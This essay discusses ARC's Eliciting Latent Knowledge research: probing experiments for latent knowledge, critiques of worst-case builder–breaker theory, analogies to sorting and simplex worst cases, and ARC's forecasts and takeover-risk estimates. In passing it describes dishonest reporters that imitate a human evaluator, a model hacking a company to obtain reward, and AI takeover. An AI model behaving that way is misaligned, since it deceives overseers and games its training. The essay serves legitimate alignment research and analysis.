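The experiments on quirky models depend most on ARC's work. Mallen and colleagues present their work as an extension of ARC's approach, and both the step from easy to hard questions and the search for anomalies come from ARC's writing. EleutherAI's *mad research update* likewise describes telling Alice's behaviour from Bob's as an instance of the problem Christiano introduced. Farquhar and colleagues could have proved their theorem without ARC, but their argument about simulated beliefs resembles ARC's idea of the human simulator.

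CCS owes less to the builder–breaker search. Burns and colleagues began with the problem that training can reward false text, and they contrast ELK, as a worst-case theoretical problem, with their own empirical one. Their method uses none of the search's counterexamples. They might have learned from its consistency round that a low loss would prove little.

Some later work is connected to ARC's problem mainly by vocabulary. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3 per cent of cases where a model's output was wrong or evasive, but it uses the term for anything a model encodes and doesn't faithfully express, even if humans could check the answer. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal adapt CCS to the different question of how a model represents harmful and safe statements. *Split Personality Training*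 (2026) cites ARC's report as one motivation for training a second persona inside a model to reveal what the model knows.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) shows how the report could still be useful to experimenters. It describes its problem in terms of the direct translator and the human simulator. Its method is to train a language model under oversight of varying quality, tell the model how good the oversight is, and then ask it to behave as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This resembles the contest proposal to train on increasingly careful judges, which ARC rejected because the model might imitate a judge only slightly better than the last. An experiment could test for that failure by withholding the best evaluators from training and checking whether the model meets their standard or only a slightly weaker one.

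### Influence on ARC

ARC's influence on these experiments is easier to trace than their influence on ARC. Christiano described anomaly detection in November 2022, a month before the CCS paper appeared, so CCS's results can't have prompted ARC's change of direction. He knew the experimental work, since Burns and colleagues thank him for discussing its longer-term impact and Farquhar and colleagues thank him for comments or conversations.

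The experiments also provide no evidence for or against ARC's later bet that networks have explanations of the kind it went on to study, because a probe can find the truth in a network that nobody can explain and can fail in one that has a good explanation. ARC's own experiments on rare outputs were more relevant to that bet, because they compared estimates with known probabilities, but they did not test whether a model's answers were honest.

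## Whether worst-case theory owes empirical predictions

Researchers outside ARC ran most of the experiments on latent knowledge in language models. The builder–breaker game did not require ARC to run any, because a strategy loses as soon as someone describes a case in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues reported in 2021 that many machine-learning researchers were sceptical of theoretical alignment research because they thought it lacked good feedback loops and was too loosely connected to real risks.

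### The complaint

Between them, several critics complain that the game's players never work with a real model, that their counterexamples may never occur, that they judge the results themselves, and that no observation could prove them wrong.

In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a visitor with a background in statistical physics who spent two weeks at ARC describes the lack of contact with real models. The visitor could make sense of ELK as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on existing networks. Others have run such experiments on quirky models, though those models were far less capable than the ones ARC worries about.

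In a review of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) announcement, the contest participant who preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduce the chance of failure also asked ARC to discuss cases of medium difficulty and say what would make it change course. The participant asked what ARC's researchers would do if they believed artificial general intelligence was two years away and they still had no worst-case solution.

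Players also decide for themselves when a story about failure is good enough. In a comment on Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021), Rohin Shah, who later helped to test contrast-consistent search, asked how they decide. His example was iterated amplification, the plan to break hard tasks into pieces that people can check. Critics had said years earlier that it would struggle to translate between two languages if the people knew only one of them. Shah thought Christiano's later reason for looking beyond iterated amplification was the same objection in a clearer form, and he wondered what had changed. Christiano answered that he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows it isn't. He had almost always been able to tell some story about how iterated amplification might fail, and he saw no clear distinction between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it.

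In the same discussion, Christiano compared a treacherous AI to a malicious file that takes over a computer when someone unzips it. He thought careful designers should be able to prevent either failure, whatever the facts about compression or neural networks turn out to be. It therefore seemed plausible to him that whether alignment is solvable doesn't depend on empirical facts, in which case no experiment could settle the question.

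Some theorists object instead that ARC is working on the wrong difficulty. The contest reviewer pointed to two 2022 posts by Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on whether ELK reaches the core of the alignment problem. In 2026 a commenter on *Returning to ARC* argued that alignment is a relation between a system, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances. Following an instruction literally can be helpful or negligent depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model. If so, even a complete account of the model's computation would not determine which parts of it matter.

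This objection is weaker against the SmartVault than against alignment in general, because people agree on what it means for a diamond to be in a room. Christiano and colleagues thought the problem's narrowness was an advantage because it let them start from a concrete case and set aside difficulties such as the incoherence of human values. But better predictions would not answer the theorists, since researchers can forecast their results perfectly and still be working on the wrong problem.

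### Why ARC plans for the worst case

ARC's main reason is that it fears a method that works at human level could fail soon afterwards. Christiano and colleagues doubted that clear warnings would come in time and thought the models of 2021 were too weak for some of the relevant experiments.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano guesses a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks most current research tries to steer how models generalise from their training, to stop them from doing harm, or to detect misalignment. He expects different ways of steering generalisation to succeed or fail together, and likewise for different ways of preventing harm. Detecting misalignment may not help much if nobody can fix it.

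He therefore presents ARC's plan as a backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. A backup can be worth developing even if people probably won't need it, so critics cannot defeat this argument by showing that the bad case is unlikely. They would have to show that it is extremely unlikely, or that ARC's work wouldn't help if it happened.

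Christiano also argues that developers who rely on ordinary training need evidence too. Ordinary training scores a model only on its behaviour in the situations developers give it, so two models that behave identically there get the same score, however differently they would behave elsewhere. Developers who rely on these scores are making an empirical bet that good behaviour will carry over to other situations. ARC wants a method that would work even if every sufficiently capable model learned to pursue whatever training rewards.

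Another reason is speed, since researchers can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. Christiano and colleagues agree that it is very hard to make robust progress without feedback from something like experiment or proof. But they think the game provides enough feedback, because they learn something whenever someone finds a clear counterexample or fails to make an idea precise.

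But the value of fast feedback depends on its accuracy, and the game's errors tend to be rejections of methods that would work in practice. Players may reject a method because it fails on a network nobody will ever build, even if it would work on every network that people do build. Testing proposals faster may therefore also lead players to discard useful ones sooner.

Christiano never expected theory to be enough. In *My research methodology* he guessed there was a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. Even if theorists found a really good algorithm, he expected investment in applied work to exceed investment in theory by orders of magnitude. By 2026 he thought that scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment research, and that he had underrated it ten years earlier.

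The argument that models are too weak to study is also less convincing now. In 2026 Christiano compared a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, an AI company, to get reward with one that would try to take over the US government. He thinks nothing conceptually surprising has to change between the two. He concludes that watching current methods fail may not inspire better ones, so researchers might as well start looking for them now. An experimenter could equally conclude that researchers can now study the relevant kind of behaviour.

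### Guarantees and forecasts

Defenders of worst-case theory can also argue that the complaint applies the wrong standard. The goal of ELK is an algorithm, and people judge algorithms by what they guarantee. Computer scientists' long experience with such guarantees shows how far this argument holds.

Merge sort, a standard method for putting lists in order, needs at most about 19 million comparisons to sort a million names, whatever order they start in. The proof doesn't help predict which lists people will want to sort, and nobody considers that a flaw.

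A simple version of the sorting algorithm quicksort compares the first name in a list with all the others, splits the list in two and repeats the process on each part. For a million names, it needs about 25 million comparisons on average if the names are shuffled, but about 500 billion if they are already in order. A theorist who points this out has made no forecast but has given programmers a good reason to change the algorithm. The warning is useful because people often sort lists that are already nearly in order.

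The simplex method finds the best solution to a problem with many linear constraints. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which the standard version takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 variables. People kept using the method because it is usually fast on the problems they have in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng later helped explain why by proving that small random changes to any problem make a version of the method efficient on average.

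Sorted lists can slow quicksort and Klee–Minty problems can slow the simplex method, but only experience could show that the first counterexample matters much more in practice. A worst-case theorem can be true without making predictions, but people need evidence to decide how much it matters. Nobody knows whether ARC's enormous predictors are more like sorted lists, which are common, or Klee–Minty problems, which are rare.

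Christiano argues that the simple cases matter. A bigger and messier network is more likely to have *some* part with any given desirable property, such as being easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in *every* part. He had also seen no alignment method that worked because a network was complicated. These points make it reasonable to start with simple cases, but they don't show how often the difficult ones arise.

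An improbable case deserves more attention if someone is searching for it. For example, an attacker can send a web server the data it takes longest to process. The SmartVault's planner searches in a similar way for plans that look good, so a reporter should work even on very unusual plans. But ARC's breaker also chooses how the predictor works inside, which the planner doesn't control. Training shapes the predictor to make good forecasts. Unless the predictor is trying to defeat the reporter, people need to plan for every possible predictor only because they don't know which kind training will produce, and experiments can reduce that ignorance.

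ARC has since relaxed this demand in part of its work. Its average-case version of the matching sampling principle concerns random instances of an architecture.

Christiano acknowledges another limit to the comparison with computer science. A theorist's hard case might be a network with two dense clusters of points joined by two lines. The theorist can specify every point and line, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. Christiano therefore accepts that the theorist's intuition about what counts as a hard case is better grounded, though he thinks the difference is usually one of degree. He doesn't sharply separate plausible stories from merely possible ones, and he is content if the most plausible remaining failure becomes less and less plausible over time.

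The builder–breaker method is a sensible way to guide a search, but it depends on judgement at every step. The 2021 rounds did not prove theorems, so they still need empirical evidence. There is a much better case for exempting ARC's later proofs about backdoors and random networks from that requirement.

### What could an observation refute?

Observations could count against some of ARC's claims but not others, so the charge that the programme is untestable is only partly right. Let W(S, p) mean that training strategy S produces an honest reporter when the predictor works in way p.

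| Claim | In symbols | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The builder's strategy works in the worst case | W(S, p) for every p | One failure, real or imagined |
| The breaker has a counterexample to it | Not W(S, p) for some possible p | An argument that this p is impossible or that S works there |
| Worst-case ELK has a solution | Some S has W(S, p) for every p | A proof that every S fails for some p |

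A single dishonest reporter in one laboratory would refute the builder's claim, but success on real networks can't refute the breaker's. No experiment could refute the claim in the last row either, though ARC accepted that the game itself might undermine it.

Lakatos would not have objected to that last claim being so well protected, since it is the hard core. His test for physics is whether the hypotheses around the core yield confirmed predictions. In ARC's game those hypotheses were the training strategies, and the breaker defeated them on paper, so there are few predictions to check. His account of mathematics is therefore the better guide.

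ARC still makes assumptions that experiments could test. In *My research methodology*, Christiano wrote that most alignment methods would probably depend on quantities that only experiments can determine. Developers might need to know whether a model can easily learn certain aspects of human preferences, or whether honest training costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as ordinary training. He said he would be "thrilled" if a method depended on clearly defined quantities whose growth researchers could track as models get larger. The 2021 report also said that knowing where a strategy could fail would show people what to measure.

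The important quantity for the penalties in the 2021 report is the predictor size at which they start to penalize direct translation more than simulating a human. ARC didn't have to predict that a human simulator would appear in the next large model. But an estimate of that size would have shown whether the counterexample was likely to matter, and nobody has produced one.

The visitor to ARC uses a comparison with bridges to explain why ARC wants to understand networks instead of only sampling them. People expect an engineer to give physical reasons, with numbers, why a bridge will stand up to traffic, heat and storms, not just to say that bridges rarely collapse. But the engineer's argument also depends on measurements of the steel's strength.

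### ARC's forecasts about itself

ARC's researchers have made several forecasts about their own work, although the game yields none about networks. The table shows the status of the main forecasts in November 2026.

| Forecast | Made in | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible story of failure | 2021 | No such strategy |
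| Significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why ELK is hard | 2021 | No solution, and a partial account of the difficulty |
| A 50 per cent chance that worst-case ELK is solvable | 2021 | Open |
| A 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that changes the picture | 2021 | Disputable |
| About a 10 per cent chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals in time | 2026 | Open |
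| If ARC fails, a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months | 2026 | Due between February and August 2027 |

The forecast for the end of 2022 is hard to score because "significant progress" towards a "clear sense" could mean many things. By then ARC had sorted the contest proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them, and it had a new plan. But it had no strategy that survived and no test case that captured a fundamental difficulty. Christiano and colleagues had written in the report that such a test case would be major progress. It seems fair to say that ARC had learned why many particular strategies fail but not whether every strategy must fail, which a generous judge could call half a success.

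The 25 per cent forecast is just as hard to judge. The move to mechanistic anomaly detection changed ARC's picture within a year, but calling it major progress assumes that the new plan was better. Whether or not it counts as major progress, the result wouldn't discredit Christiano, because an event with a 25 per cent chance should happen one time in four.

Only a solution or a proof of impossibility can settle whether worst-case ELK is solvable. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle the question because it doesn't cover every kind of strategy.

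Another forecast that Christiano and colleagues made in 2021 turned out better. They expected to make rapid incremental progress, and that if they eventually got stuck, the problem would look very different by then. Progress was slower than they hoped, but ARC did get stuck on a different problem, which was how to say exactly what it means for a network to produce an output for the wrong reason.

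The earlier figure of 50 per cent is the chance that a solution to ELK exists, while the later figure of 10 per cent is the chance that ARC reaches a different set of goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Because the two estimates are of different outcomes, the fall from one to the other isn't simply a loss of confidence.

### What failure would look like

The 2026 forecast is more useful than the older ones because Christiano defines success. ARC must be able to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, and the methods must work on models trained on real-world data. The explanations must also yield estimates of the quality ARC is aiming for, including answers to questions that sampling can't settle but that should be easy for anyone who understood the model.

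He doesn't name a single result that would make ARC give up. In the comments, he says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training does. If ARC still can't explain the small AlgZoo networks by August 2027, its bet that explanations are tractable will look poor. That would not refute its other bet, that good explanations exist.

One commenter thought the project sounded like a bet that P equals NP, and was confident it would fail. If P equalled NP, computers could quickly solve any puzzle whose solutions they can quickly check, which most experts consider very unlikely. Christiano replied that the project might well fail, but that it isn't really related to P and NP. ARC is betting that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Training has already found the behaviour, so the bet doesn't require a fast way to solve every puzzle.

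If no failure is apparent by August 2027, that will be only modest evidence of success. Suppose a failing programme has a 50 per cent chance of showing it by then. This is an invented figure, because Christiano says only that the probability is "significant". Starting from a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance after a year with no visible failure would be

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.18,

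or 18 per cent. An explanation of a trained network that earlier methods couldn't handle would count for much more.

ARC described its conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest one of its researchers had seen since 2022. This is again an insider's judgement, but outsiders can check the result for random networks that followed. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to part of the first step of a proof by induction, in which a mathematician proves the simplest case and then shows that each case leads to the next. ARC expects the later step, from random networks to trained ones, to be much harder.

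Christiano has since become more worried about how much time is left. In September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that fully automating AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. That November, in Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development doesn't slow down. Patel reports that Christiano doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control such a system. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution as they rapidly improve.

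If AI systems do that research, people will have to judge whether it is any good. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the kinds of alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments, formal methods or both. ARC's newer work on estimation fits this description. A machine that played the builder–breaker game would be harder to supervise, because people would have to decide whether each of its imagined failures was plausible.

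These short timelines also partly answer the contest reviewer. Christiano now thinks superintelligence may be less than two years away, and ARC has no worst-case solution to ELK. He went back to ARC anyway, to work on explanations for neural networks. He expects any failure to be apparent by August 2027, three months before the end of the year to which he gave that one-in-three chance.
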